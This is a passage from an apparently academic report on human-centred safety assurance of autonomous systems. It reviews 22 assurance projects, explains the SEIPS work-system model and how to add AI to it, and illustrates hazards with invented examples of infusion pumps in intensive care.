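Some teams also studied how people would work with the technology. A project on physically assistive robots used a survey and a literature review to find out what training healthcare staff would need. The air traffic control project used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. This lets designers watch how controllers would work with a tool before it exists.

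Far fewer projects analysed the safety of the whole system. Preston and colleagues describe these projects as a minority and name four examples. Three used STPA, a method for finding hazards that arise from inadequate control, and one of those three also used FRAM, which models how variation in everyday activities spreads. The fourth was ASSIST, a project on AI for the Welsh ambulance service. It was also the only one of the 22 projects to use a method for understanding the wider work system.

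The count of "only one" depends on how the reviewers classified the projects. Their table describes the medication project as a study of "the clinical system rather than the technology itself", which sounds much like a study of the wider work system. STPA and FRAM also require an analyst to look beyond a single component. Adding the medication project and the three that used STPA raises the total to five out of 22, which is still less than a quarter.

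The judgements about what projects could have gained vary in strength. One of the better ones applies a standard that the project set for itself. The team behind TIGARS, an automotive project that used both STPA and FRAM, wrote that an assurance case should cover at least what the system is, the environment it will work in, how much trust that environment requires, whether the system is trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether it will remain so after the environment changes. Preston and colleagues argue that analysing the work system would have given the team a fuller account of the environment and of how the new technology might change it.

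The reviewers' comment on the sepsis project is less specific. That team followed AMLAS, the York guidance on machine-learned components, and the reviewers think the team could have taken a socio-technical view at several stages. They may be right, but they don't identify a hazard in intensive care that the team would have found by doing so.

### Robots on a fruit farm

The review's main example of a project that may have missed hazards is MeSAPro, which studied robots in soft-fruit production. The University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)* reports that agricultural workers make up 1 per cent of the British workforce but suffer 20 per cent of all deaths at work. Their death rate is therefore about 25 times that of other workers. These figures cover all farming, including work with livestock and heavy machinery, and picking strawberries is presumably much safer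 than average.

The University of Lincoln and SAGA Robotics had already developed fleets of robots to monitor, harvest and transport the fruit. MeSAPro aimed to make them safe around people. The team described four scenarios for using robots in the harvest, looked in each for the critical points where safety could fail, and worked out measures to reduce the danger. It then began adding these measures to the software of the Thorvald, a robot already in commercial use, and demonstrated a safety system that detects people. It also began to verify the safety system formally, which means proving mathematically that the design meets its requirements.

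The team scored the severity of its hazards, but Preston and colleagues could not tell whether it had considered the full system when listing them. They would have liked the scenarios to include what was already on the farm and how it might interact with the robots.

An invented case shows the sort of hazard they have in mind. A farm pays its pickers by weight. A robot comes down the row to collect full trays and stops whenever it detects a person within a set distance. The pickers soon notice that they lose money each time it stops, so they let it pass by stepping out of the row onto a track that tractors use. The robot meets all its safety requirements, and the team's severity scores for a collision with it may be accurate, but the danger now comes from the tractors. An analyst who had asked how the farm pays its pickers would have had a better chance of foreseeing this.

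The reviewers do not name a hazard that MeSAPro missed, so they have shown only that the list may be incomplete. That is already a problem in a safety case, because whoever wants to run the robots must show that the list is complete enough.

### The limits of the review

All 22 projects came from one funding programme, worth £12 million according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Are we right not to trust autonomous vehicles*, so they are not a sample of the industry. Because the programme was about assurance, its teams probably thought harder about safety than most developers do, so the neglect of work systems may be worse elsewhere. But some large companies employ human factors specialists whom a small research project could not afford. The review cannot show which of these differences matters more.

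Many of the projects also had other aims. The satellite project was about assuring machine learning on board small satellites, and one of the maritime projects was about legal liability. A researcher who develops a way to verify neural networks has not failed at human-centred assurance, but had a different aim. It is perhaps fairer to criticise the programme as a whole than the individual teams. If only one to five of the 22 projects study the work system, few people are producing evidence about it.

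Preston and colleagues do not publish their criteria for what counted as human-centred, and they give few exact counts apart from the figure for ASSIST. They cite each project's page on the university's website, though they also drew on SafeSCAD's final report. A team may well have spent weeks watching people work and left it out of the summary.

The judgements about added value are easy to reach in hindsight, because a broader analysis could nearly always have found something more. A stricter test would require the reviewers to name a hazard that a project overlooked and show that a work-system method finds it. They could also have estimated how long the extra analysis would take, since a team with a fixed budget would have to drop other work to do it.

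The reviewers' criticism is somewhat more credible because the projects belong to a programme that their own university, York, helped to run. But they also plan to develop a framework for human-centred assurance, so they have an interest in finding that projects need one.

### A comparison with published research on human-centred AI

A wider search of the literature found a similar shortage of methods. Bevilacqua, Bailoni and colleagues, in *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (2025), searched three databases for work on human-centred AI in design between January 2018 and October 2023. They retrieved 1,035 records and included 14 studies, six of them about health. Their procedure was more formal than the York review's, with a protocol registered in advance and two reviewers independently assessing each record.

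The two reviews also selected their material differently. Preston and colleagues looked for human-centred work in a set of projects, while Bevilacqua and colleagues searched for studies of human-centred AI. Even among these studies, only eight of the 14 described a design method. Three used human-centred design methods and two used personas, which are profiles of imaginary typical users. The others used techniques such as focus groups and interviews, which designers already use for products without AI.

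These studies were mostly about serving needs and consulting users. Trustworthiness was the most common design principle, appearing in six studies, followed by explainability in four. Hughes, Jia and colleagues have since published a scoping review on explainability alone, *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2026). Safety appeared as a principle in only two of the 14 studies. Of the 21 principles listed, the closest to the organisation of work is decision-making authority, which appeared once. Bevilacqua and colleagues partly recognise this gap, naming the integration of AI into clinical workflows as a continuing challenge.

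None of the 14 studies allowed a comparison between techniques, yet Bevilacqua and colleagues write that their review demonstrates the importance of involving users from the earliest stages. They are probably right that early involvement matters, but studies without a comparison can't demonstrate it. Preston and colleagues similarly conclude that human-centred approaches are beneficial overall, although none of their 22 cases measures the benefit. A direct test would give the same fruit-picking robot to two teams, have only one of them study the farm as a work system, and compare each team's list of hazards with what goes wrong over a few harvests.

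## The work-system model

The work-system model treats work as the product of interactions between six elements, including people, tasks and the external environment. An assurer can use it to decide what to examine on a ward, a ship or a fruit farm. Its best-known form is SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, which began at the University of Wisconsin-Madison as a model for healthcare. SEIPS combines a theory about stress at work with a way of judging the quality of medical care.

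### Balance theory and Donabedian's model

Michael Smith and Pascale Carayon published the balance theory of stress in 1989. They divided a job into five elements: the person, the tasks, the technology, the physical environment and the organisation. Any of these can put a load on the person, such as noise, time pressure or a machine that keeps failing. A person who carries too much load for too long becomes stressed and eventually ill. Any element can also relieve a load that comes from another. If the layout of a hospital unit prevents a nurse from seeing all her patients, her manager can give her patients in neighbouring beds. If the unit is short of nursing assistants, nurses who readily help each other may still cope.

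A manager who cannot fix the worst feature of a job can therefore still improve the job by changing something else. But the theory provides no way to measure one element against another, so nobody can calculate how much teamwork makes up for a missing assistant. Such compensation can also be fragile. A unit that copes with poor staffing because its nurses get on well may stop coping when two of them leave.

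Avedis Donabedian, a physician, proposed judging the quality of care by its structure, process and outcome. Structure means the staff, equipment, buildings and organisation. Process is what people do in giving and receiving care, and outcome is what happens to the patient. Structure affects process, which affects outcome. Donabedian began with the performance of doctors and other practitioners, and hospitals tended to use his model to find out who had done badly, paying less attention to the layout of the ward and the state of its equipment.

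### The versions of SEIPS

The first SEIPS model appeared in 2006. Carayon, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) recall in *SEIPS 3.0* that the team replaced Donabedian's structure with the work system and added outcomes for workers, such as stress and burnout, to those for patients. The team found it harder to agree on the meaning of process. Its engineers saw a process as turning inputs into outputs, while its health scientists kept Donabedian's meaning. The 2006 model also covered processes that support care, such as maintenance, cleaning and supply, because an intensive care nurse cannot work safely in an unstocked isolation room.

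SEIPS 2.0 followed in 2013. It gave more attention to the work that patients and their families do, and it introduced three concepts:

- **Configuration** is the set of elements, and links between them, that shapes a particular piece of work at a particular moment. Most of what is on a ward has little effect on any one task, so the analyst picks out the part that does.
- **Engagement** concerns who does the work, separately or together. An agent performs some or all of it, and a co-agent contributes indirectly or passively.
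- **Adaptation** is the way the system changes in response to its own results or to something new, whether or not anybody planned the change.

A project at an Israeli hospital illustrates these concepts. In *No one size fits all*, Zisberg, Agmon and colleagues (2018) used SEIPS 2.0 to find out why older patients walked so little during their stay, which can leave them weaker when they go home. The agents were the patients, their relatives, nurses, nursing assistants and physiotherapists, and doctors were co-agents. They disagreed on what the task was. Nurses counted a move from bed to chair as mobility, and some physiotherapists accepted stepping on the spot. A health ministry document made nurses mainly responsible for getting patients moving, but the staff did not know about it. They did know about preventing falls, which the hospital monitored closely, and patients moved less as a result.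 That trade-off is an example of unplanned adaptation, and the configuration behind it includes a regulation, a quality target, a shortage of walking frames and the staff's ideas about walking.

SEIPS 3.0, published in 2020, follows the patient over time and from place to place. A patient may go from an emergency department to a hospital ward, then to a nursing facility and a physiotherapy clinic, each a work system with its own staff and rules. Carayon and her co-authors wanted analysts to look at the boundaries between these systems, where information can arrive late or not at all. They cite a 2017 study by Werner and colleagues of older people who went from hospital to skilled nursing care at home, which found problems that an analyst studying only the hospital would have missed. At every stage there was confusion about who was responsible for the patient's medicines. Some employees made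 up for it by going well beyond their jobs, collecting medicines from the pharmacy or giving patients money for prescriptions.

SEIPS 101, from 2021, simplifies the model for people without training in human factors and adds no theory. It groups the parts of the work system into people, environments, tools and tasks (PETT). The environments are physical, organisational and external, so PETT still covers all six elements. SEIPS 101 also came with a set of simple tools for mapping a work system. The later versions of SEIPS have not replaced the earlier ones, and NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference and work system explorer* (2022) combines SEIPS 2.0 with SEIPS 101.

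### The six elements

**People** are all those who do or receive the work, including any of their characteristics that affect it. *Opportunities for Outpatient Pharmacy Services for Patients with Cystic Fibrosis* gives age and expertise as examples. A nurse in her first week and a nurse with ten years' experience have the same job title but are different elements in a work system. Benjamin and Giuliano (2024), in *Work Systems Analysis of Emergency Nurse Patient Flow Management*, list burnout among the personal characteristics that affect how emergency nurses work, whereas Carayon and her co-authors list it among the outcomes. It can be both, because burnout that results from the work then becomes part of the work system.

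**Tasks** are the specific actions that make up a larger process, such as changing an empty bag of fluid. They differ in complexity, difficulty, variety, ambiguity and sequence. A patient's illness is harder to classify. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (Yen, Epling and colleagues, 2026), a review of diagnostic errors, puts overlapping symptoms under tasks because they make the task of diagnosis harder. Another analyst might put them under people because the patient has them.

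**Tools and technology** are the things people use to do their tasks, from a thermometer to an electronic health record. The extended model, described later, shows AI as a separate element. Procedures are a borderline case. Yen and colleagues put checklists under tools and clinical guidelines under tasks, while SEIPS 101 counts procedures as part of the organisation. It is probably best to split a procedure into its parts. The printed checklist is a tool, which may be illegible or missing. The rule that staff must complete it belongs to the organisation, and managers may fail to enforce it. Filling it in is a task, which staff may not have time to do.

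**Organisation** covers the structures people set up to arrange time, space, resources and activity, such as rotas, roles and training, and the culture that grows up around them. Some of these depend heavily on one person. A nurse told Benjamin and Giuliano that everyone in her department used to know the targets, which were less than 20 minutes for a patient to see a doctor and less than seven for a discharge. Then the manager left, and the new one had no real guidance. The targets were part of the organisation, but an analyst who left the manager out of the people element would not have expected them to fade.

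**Physical environment** means the layout, lighting, noise, temperature and other features of the workplace. It includes equipment that is in the way, though the same equipment counts as a tool when it is in use. Another nurse described an isolation room whose entrance area had become storage for machines that needed charging, so she had to move them to reach the sterile gloves.

The **external environment** is everything outside the organisation that affects the work, such as laws, regulators, suppliers and the economy. What counts as outside depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Benjamin and Giuliano studied emergency departments, so they counted the rest of the hospital as external, including an understaffed scanning service that had kept patients waiting for four hours. The hospital's chief executive would see the same delay as an internal problem.

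Disagreements like these do little harm when an analyst only wants to avoid overlooking something. They matter more when someone counts the problems in each category. If one hospital reports 12 organisational problems and another reports five, the difference may come from how the analysts sorted them.

### Processes, outcomes and feedback

A process is larger than a task. Giving a drug, for example, includes prescribing, preparing, checking, administering and monitoring, and several people may share these tasks. SEIPS diagrams usually show the work system on the left, processes in the middle and outcomes on the right, connected by arrows. Carayon and her co-authors warn against taking this separation literally, because the work system and the process are two views of the same work.

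Other arrows run back from outcomes to the work system. Some of this feedback is deliberate, as when a hospital reviews its drug errors and buys different labels, but some happens without any decision. If a nurse skips a check on a busy night and no harm follows, she is a little more likely to skip it again, and after a year the whole ward may have stopped doing it. A safety case that describes the ward as it was when analysed will then be out of date.

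The outcomes include those for workers and the organisation as well as for patients. Harm to a nurse matters in itself, and it also affects patients later. A nurse with back pain has less strength and attention for her work, and when exhausted nurses resign, those who remain have more to do and less experience to draw on.

Studying only one group can also make a change seem better than it is. In some hospitals, a team of specially certified nurses inserts long catheters that reach the large veins through the arm, which saves doctors a time-consuming procedure. But the nurses' workload can grow as more patients receive these catheters, and a study of the doctors' work alone would show the time saved without the added work for nurses.

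### An infusion pump in intensive care

In this invented example, a nurse is looking after a patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion of noradrenaline. An ordinary syringe pump with no software to recognise drugs or check doses delivers the infusion. The nurse sets a rate in millilitres per hour, and the pump delivers the syringe's contents at that rate, whatever they are.

The doctor has prescribed 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the patient weighs 80 kilograms. That comes to 0.1 × 80 × 60 = 480 micrograms an hour. The usual syringe holds 4 milligrams in 50 millilitres, or 80 micrograms per millilitre, so the correct rate is 6 millilitres an hour.

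| Element | In this case |
|---|---|
| People | An experienced nurse, just back from a week off and near the end of a night shift; a sedated patient; one colleague nearby |
| Tasks | Replace the syringe before it runs out, confirm the drug and strength, set the rate, record the change |
| Tools and technology | The pump, the syringe and its label, the prescription chart, the blood pressure monitor |
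| Organisation | A rule that two nurses check each new syringe; few staff at night; notices about drugs go out by email |
| Physical environment | Lights dimmed so that patients can sleep; single rooms with closed doors |
| External environment | A manufacturer that has run short of the usual syringes |

Because of the shortage, the pharmacy has sent double-strength syringes, with 8 milligrams in 50 millilitres. Its email about the change arrived while the nurse was away. At four in the morning the old syringe is nearly empty, and her colleague is busy with another patient behind a closed door. The nurse cannot wait long, because noradrenaline wears off within minutes and her patient's blood pressure would drop. In the dim light she reads the drug's name on the label but misses the strength. She fits the syringe and restarts the pump at 6 millilitres an hour.

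The correct rate is now 3 millilitres an hour. The patient receives 960 micrograms an hour instead of 480, and his blood pressure climbs until the monitor sounds an alarm. The nurse finds the mistake and lowers the rate, but the patient has been at risk of a bleed or an abnormal heart rhythm for several minutes. The nurse goes home shaken. The pump delivered exactly 6 millilitres an hour, as its specification requires, and a bench test would have found no fault.

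What happens afterwards depends on the feedback. The ward's manager might remind everyone to read labels carefully, which would leave the shortage, the lighting and the staffing unchanged. Or she might have two nurses check the next syringe at the start of the shift, when both are free and the lights are still on.

### Why fifteen pairs are not enough

Six elements make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Checking all 15 is a sensible way to start looking for interactions, but it might not reveal the overdose.

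Suppose that the overdose needs three conditions: a double-strength syringe, light too dim to read the strength, and no colleague to check. An analyst who takes these conditions in pairs, and assumes that all else is normal, reasons as follows:

- Strong syringe and dim light: the colleague notices the strength.
- Strong syringe and no colleague: the nurse reads the strength herself.
- Dim light and no colleague: the syringe is the usual one, so the old rate is correct.

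Each pair of conditions looks safe, and only all three together lead to harm. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of elements. Six elements can form 57 different groups of two or more, of which 42 have at least three members.

Even 57 is too low, because each element contains many things that can interact. Two nurses may each believe that the other has checked the syringe, which is an interaction within the people element. In the Tempe car, Volvo's braking system and Uber's were both part of the technology element. The direction and timing of an effect also matter. Fatigue makes checking less reliable, and constant checking makes people tired. A closed door that is harmless in the afternoon may be a hazard at four in the morning.

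An analyst can record some of this by starting from a factor instead of a pair. The *Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) worksheet*, from New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission, has a row for each factor and a column for each element, and users enter plus or minus signs where the factor helps or hinders. In one of its examples, a hospital asks staff for their views before buying surgical tools, and this gets plus signs in four columns. A real hospital has hundreds or thousands of people, tools and tasks, so nobody could examine every combination. Analysts have to choose the relevant ones, and they need to know the work well to do that sensibly.

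### Alter's work system theory

Researchers in information systems give the term "work system" a different meaning. Steven Alter, who developed work system theory, defines a work system as one in which people, machines or both use resources to produce something for customers. *Applying Socio-technical Thinking in the Competitive, Agile, Lean, Data-Driven World* (Alter, 2019) describes nine elements of a work system: participants, information, technologies, processes and activities, products and services, customers, environment, infrastructure and strategies. The theory also includes a model of how work systems change through planned projects and workarounds.

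Some of the differences are only in arrangement. Alter puts processes inside the work system, for example, while SEIPS diagrams usually show them beside it. The difference in purpose matters more. SEIPS has a person at its centre, and its users ask whether the system supports that person's performance and well-being. Alter puts the customer at the top of his diagram because he thinks work systems exist to produce things for customers.

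The two models also differ on whether a work system needs people. Alter (2024), in *Applications of AI in sociotechnical work systems*, imagines a company that hires easily replaced workers and could leave every step of the hiring to software. The hiring system would then have no participants, so he would no longer call it socio-technical, but he would still call it a work system. In SEIPS it could not be a work system, because people are at the centre of the model. A developer who says she has assured "the whole work system" might therefore mean, in Alter's sense, that she has tested software that runs by itself. In human-centred assurance, the term has the SEIPS meaning.

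Alter's list does have one advantage, a separate category for information. In the infusion example, the most important thing missing was the information that the strength had changed. A SEIPS user would have to look for it under the label, the email or the nurse's memory, and could overlook it while filling in the other categories.

### Classification without prediction

Kushniruk and Kaufman (2025) call SEIPS a widely used framework in *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, their review of recent research. Wide use is weak evidence that the model works, and one can reasonably object that it classifies without predicting. Someone who fills in all six elements for the infusion pump has a good description of the ward but no estimate of how often an overdose will happen, or of whether better lighting would prevent more overdoses than another nurse would. It is also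 hard to think of an observation that would prove the model wrong, since almost any cause of an accident fits one of its elements.

Benjamin and Giuliano's study illustrates the problem. They held interviews and focus groups with 27 emergency nurses and spent 64 hours observing four departments. They developed their themes first, then noticed that these closely matched SEIPS and sorted them into its elements. The match is mildly encouraging because SEIPS had not guided the analysis, but nearly any concern could fit a category as broad as "organisation". The study covers only the work-system part of SEIPS, and Benjamin and Giuliano call for further research to measure how the factors they found affect patient flow.

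The model's breadth is also a drawback when people apply it to a particular problem. Yen and colleagues explain that the categories in SEIPS are general to suit many kinds of healthcare work. To use it for diagnostic errors, they had to add more specific categories, such as inaccurate test results and poor handovers.

The same review supports the complaint that interactions often go unanalysed. Yen and colleagues found that researchers typically discuss the causes of diagnostic error in isolation. Their review describes several links between elements, such as how short consultations and noise can combine with a doctor's cognitive biases, but a narrative review cannot measure how strong these links are. Interactions are the main reason for using a work-system model, so a study that only lists problems under six headings leaves out the most useful part.

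*Using SEIPS to focus codesign for improved Emergency Department care for adults* reports that people most often use the model to trace unwanted outcomes back to areas for improvement. The study, conducted in three Australian emergency departments, began instead with the outcomes that patients and staff wanted. An assurer has to work forwards in a similar way, because the technology may not have been introduced yet, in which case there are no accidents to trace.

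Despite these criticisms, a classification can be useful without being a predictive theory. An analyst can use it as a reminder to ask about the lighting and the supplier, then estimate the danger with other methods. Zisberg and colleagues used SEIPS in this way. Using the model led them to compare the ministry's rules with the ward's habits. To find out how far patients needed to walk, which the model could not show, they fitted patients with movement sensors. Nearly all of those who took at least 900 steps a day avoided a serious loss of function. Of the 189 patients with complete data, 71 walked less than that. The hospital then made nurses responsible for assessing mobility and nursing assistants responsible for supporting it. Preliminary results suggested that patients walked more, which supports the new arrangements more strongly than it supports the model used to help design them.

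## Adding autonomous technology to the model

The syringe pump in the infusion example belongs under tools and technology, because a nurse decides the rate and the pump delivers it. A pump that set its own rate would still be equipment, but it would also do part of the nurse's job. In *A sociotechnical systems framework for the application of artificial intelligence in health care delivery* (2022), Megan Salwei and Pascale Carayon, a co-creator of SEIPS, proposed a way to analyse such changes.

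### Fit, workflow and decisions

Owoyemi and colleagues, whose team included Salwei, summarise the framework as three requirements:

- AI should fit the elements of the work system, such as the people, their tasks and the rooms they work in.
- It should fit the flow of clinical work over time.
- It should support people's decisions and be transparent enough for clinicians to trust it.

In *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, Owoyemi (2025) holds that AI can become part of clinical work only if it fits the work system around it.

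The sepsis alert in Chicago met some of these requirements better than others. Staff liked having it inside the electronic health record, where they could order laboratory tests directly. But they would have preferred to receive it at their workstations, because alerts in patients' rooms gave them one more thing to attend to. The timing was a bigger problem, as alerts on the wheeled computers staff take around the ward were especially disruptive in emergencies. The alert also did not let staff break off a task and return to it, an ability included in Salwei's model of workflow. The screen gave limited help with decisions because it showed no trends and staff had to leave the alert to review the patient's chart.

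The interviews illustrate the framework but do not test it. The researchers took some of their categories from the framework before they began coding, which made many of their findings likely to fit it.

AI can also fit well into a clinic and still be unsafe. A dosing recommendation could arrive at the right moment, on the right screen, with a clear explanation, and be wrong. Staff would probably follow it more readily because it suited their work. An assurer can use the three requirements to look for problems, but she should not treat good integration as evidence of safety.

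Preston and colleagues take the model beyond healthcare. They reproduce an extended version of SEIPS, which they credit to Salwei, to show how future AI might interact with the other parts of a work system, and they call AI "just one such element". They are concerned with assurance, whereas Salwei and Carayon were concerned with using AI to deliver care. Preston and colleagues do not explain why AI should be a separate element when the model already has one for technology.

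### Tool, participant or separate element

Whether AI is classed as a tool or a participant in the work system affects what an assurer looks for. If it is a tool, the assurer asks whether it works and whether people can use it. If it is a participant, the assurer also asks who gave it the job, what it may decide, who supervises it and how it hands work to others.

There is a good case for calling AI a tool, since the model already has a place for tools and people remain answerable for how they use them. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that legal accountability must still rest with humans. Alter adds that an organisation testing software may not be able to tell whether it uses AI, and doubts that this matters if the software is efficient, reliable and ethical. It does matter somewhat to an assurer, because she can't inspect behaviour learned from data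 the way she can inspect a written rule.

The case for calling AI a participant begins with what it does. Alter's definition of a work system allows machines to perform the work, and he defines an agent as a person or thing that carries out delegated tasks and can sense, decide and act autonomously. But he is cautious about calling AI a participant. In his hiring example, he lists only people as participants and classes the software that ranks applicants as technology, even though his list of activities has the same software selecting the shortlist and evaluating the candidates. An analyst who read only the list of participants would miss the software's role in rejecting applicants.

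Hölzle and Haner (2025), of the German industrial engineering institute Fraunhofer IAO, go further in *Human-Centered AI-Paired Work Systems* by allowing for AI as an actor alongside people. They point out that existing models assume that only people act, while everything else is passive or largely predictable. They compare AI with working animals. A sheepdog judges for itself which way to run, so listing it as equipment would leave out most of what it does. Hölzle and Haner accept that people still mainly use AI as a tool. When AI is an actor in their model, it may work under human supervision, work next to people on separate tasks, coach them or supervise them. The division of work can also change from one stage of a job to the next.

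The drawback of listing technology as a participant is that SEIPS treats participants' well-being as an outcome. A nurse can be exhausted, injured or blamed, but the model has no such outcomes for software. If a hospital lists a pump among its staff, a manager may be tempted to count it as a staff member when planning the night shift.

Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, describe AI as a tool that can also become a collaborator, provided that people lead the collaboration and keep ultimate authority over decisions. In their framework, AI stays in the technical part of the system, which designers should improve together with the social part. They based these principles on a review of earlier work and say that the principles still need validation. "Ultimate authority" also needs more detail before anyone can use it in a safety case, because a nurse,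 for example, may have the right to overrule a machine but no time to do so.

Cognitive work analysis, an established method for designing complex systems, postpones the question of who or what will do the work. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) explains that analysts begin with the purposes of the work and the constraints on how it can achieve them, then describe the activity needed. At neither step do they assume that a person or a machine will do it. They turn to the organisation of the work only in the fourth of five stages.

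This order helps because the best division of work can depend on the situation. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an ambulance service has to respond to a broken leg and a heart attack. Software assigns the nearest ambulance with first-aid staff to the broken leg and the nearest with a resuscitation team to the heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack than the resuscitation team is, and sends both ambulances there so that the crew can help until the team arrives. On a busier night, she might do better to accept the software's plan, so a fixed rule that gives dispatching to either the software or the dispatcher would not suit both nights.

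An assurer usually receives a product after its designers have divided up the work, but she can still use the early steps to find out what the work achieved before a machine took it over. For example, a nurse who adjusts an infusion also looks at the patient.

A more practical reason to treat AI as a separate element is that it makes the analyst examine the AI's connections with everything else. If she lists a self-adjusting pump under tools, alongside the thermometers, she may describe it in one line and move on. But a separate element can also make the AI seem like the main subject and everything else like its surroundings. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) instead treats an AI tool as a component of an "intervention ensemble", the set of practices that together benefit patients. This better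 describes what a hospital should evaluate, but it does not provide a list of interactions to check.

Treating the AI as a separate element of the model is probably the most useful choice for finding hazards. This is a way to organise the analysis and doesn't imply anything about whether software is a colleague. The analyst should also record what the AI does, because products with the same label can play very different parts in the work. Alter's six roles can help with this. In order of increasing involvement, the software can monitor the work, provide information, provide capabilities such as analysis, control activities, share activities with people, or carry them out alone.

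### An alarm, a pump and a task manager

Alter classes alarms under controlling activities, although a sepsis alert leaves the treatment to people. Little is lost by calling the alert a tool, as long as the analyst asks how it affects the work between people. Owoyemi and colleagues cite another study in which the alerts went to specially trained nurses, who then notified the doctors. This took some pressure off the other clinicians. Making that improvement required looking beyond the screen, but not deciding whether the alert was a participant.

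A self-adjusting pump carries out an activity on its own. Calling it a "tool" hides the most important change, which is that the software now makes a decision the nurse used to make. An assurer needs to know who delegated that decision, within what limits, and what happens when the software reaches a limit. She can ask these questions without classifying the pump under "people" in the model.

A software agent that assigns tasks to staff is the hardest to classify. *Algorithmic Management* traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues about ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft, where software assigns, optimises and evaluates people's work. A hospital could use a similar agent to decide which nurse answers the next call. The agent is a tool for the manager who sets it up, but for the nurse it is closer to a supervisor, one of the roles in Hölzle and Haner's model. It also takes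 over part of the organisation element, which includes rotas and the division of work.

Suppose the agent sends a nurse to another room because the record shows her as free, when she is waiting beside a patient whose blood pressure worries her. Under Xu and Gao's principle, a person should have the final say, but it doesn't specify who. If only the manager can change the assignment and she went home at six, nobody on the ward has that authority at four in the morning. The nurse may still get the blame. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* argues that accountability should match control, and warns that it often falls on individual users who have little control or understanding.

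The agent might also help the nurse in one way and harm her in another. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* uses a model in which well-being depends on both the demands of a job, such as interruptions and administrative work, and its resources, such as professional autonomy. Software that assigns tasks could reduce both her administrative work and her autonomy.

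Hölzle and Haner expect many workers to have a personal AI agent as well as one for the task, so they propose treating a person with both agents as the smallest unit of analysis. For example, a nurse's personal agent might remind her to turn a patient just as the ward's agent sends her elsewhere. Unless the two agents can settle such conflicts, she has to do it herself. An analyst who recorded "AI" as a single item could easily miss these conflicts.

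### When the pump sets the dose

In the invented infusion example, the hospital now replaces the ordinary syringe pump with one that adjusts the noradrenaline itself. The doctor prescribes a target average blood pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) instead of a dose. Every minute, the software compares the reading from the patient's monitor with the target, then raises or lowers the infusion rate a little, up to a maximum that the doctor has set. The developers used machine learning to predict how strongly a patient will respond to each change.

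The new pump is in use on the night of the syringe shortage. The nurse fits a double-strength syringe and leaves the rate and the strength setting as they were. At 6 millilitres an hour, the patient receives 960 micrograms an hour instead of the 480 he needs. His pressure starts to rise, so the software lowers the rate until the pressure is back on target, which happens at about 3 millilitres an hour. Each millilitre contains 160 micrograms, so he is again receiving about 480 micrograms an hour. The overdose lasts only a few minutes, and perhaps no alarm sounds.

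The strength setting is still wrong, however. The pump calculates the dose as 3 × 80 = 240 micrograms an hour, or 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and sends that figure to the patient's chart. When a doctor reads the chart in the morning, the patient seems to need half as much noradrenaline as he did the evening before. She may conclude that he is recovering and plan to move him out of intensive care. If the next syringe has the usual strength, 3 millilitres an hour will give him only half the dose he needs, and his blood pressure will drop until the software raises the rate.

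The new pump is therefore safer than the old one in the minutes after the mistake but may be more dangerous over the following hours, because it corrects the effect so well that nobody looks for the cause. With the old pump, an alarm led the nurse to the error.

Internal bleeding could lead to a similar problem. As the patient loses blood, his pressure falls and the software raises the rate to compensate, so the monitor continues to show about 65. A nurse who had turned up the old pump three times in an hour would have wondered why and probably called a doctor. The software can make the same three changes without anybody noticing. An alert for a rapidly rising rate would help, but the designers would need to realise that the nurse's adjustments had also served as a warning to think of adding one.

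### Six new pairs

Counting AI separately gives the work system seven elements and 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. Fifteen of these were already in the model, and the other six each connect AI with one of the original elements. Here is one safety question for each new pair.

| New pair | Safety question | Why it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| AI and people | Can the nurse see how the rate has changed over the past few hours? | A steady pressure can hide a patient who is getting worse |
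| AI and tasks | Does changing the syringe require the nurse to confirm its strength? | The software can correct the dose and leave the chart wrong |
| AI and tools and technology | What does the pump do if the pressure reading is lost or implausible? | The software cannot see the patient, only the monitor's signal |
| AI and organisation | Who may change the target, and who checks the pump at night? | Two people may each think that the other is responsible |
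| AI and physical environment | Can moving the patient or the bed make the reading wrong? | A sensor 10 centimetres below the heart reads about 7 mmHg too high, so the software gives too little of the drug |
| AI and external environment | Who repeats the tests when the manufacturer updates the software? | The safety case may describe an earlier version |

These questions are only a start, but working through the elements in order protects against some omissions. Owoyemi's checklist for clinical AI has 35 questions, based on 20 earlier publications, interviews with users and a survey of health professionals. It covers training, irrelevant alerts and data that change over time, but no question mentions lighting, noise or room layout. The checklist does include a simulation in realistic conditions, which might reveal such problems. One professional who commented on the first draft, which had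 45 questions, warned that people tend to gloss over long checklists, and this could also happen with 21 pairs.

The question about updates is especially hard if the software continues to learn from patients after the hospital installs it. A developer can freeze the software between scheduled updates so that regulators and users know which version they have. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting dilemma. In acute care, software that kept learning might make better decisions, and the difference could determine whether a patient lives. But a frozen version is much easier to assure because earlier test results still apply to it.

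As before, checking pairs of elements does not cover every interaction. Adding the AI as a seventh element raises the number of possible groups of two or more from 57 to 120, so 63 groups include the AI. The misleading chart depends on the software's correction, the syringe and its strength setting, the supplier's shortage and a doctor who trusts the figure. Someone who checked only the pump with the syringe would find that the patient soon received the right dose, and would miss the misleading chart.

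### Changes in the old pairs

An assurer could answer all six questions well and still miss a hazard, because a new technology also affects interactions that it isn't directly part of. Preston and colleagues give the example of autonomous technology in intensive care, which could change how nurses and patients interact and take nurses away from the bedside. The nurse and the patient both belong to the people element, so their relationship isn't one of the 15 original pairs either.

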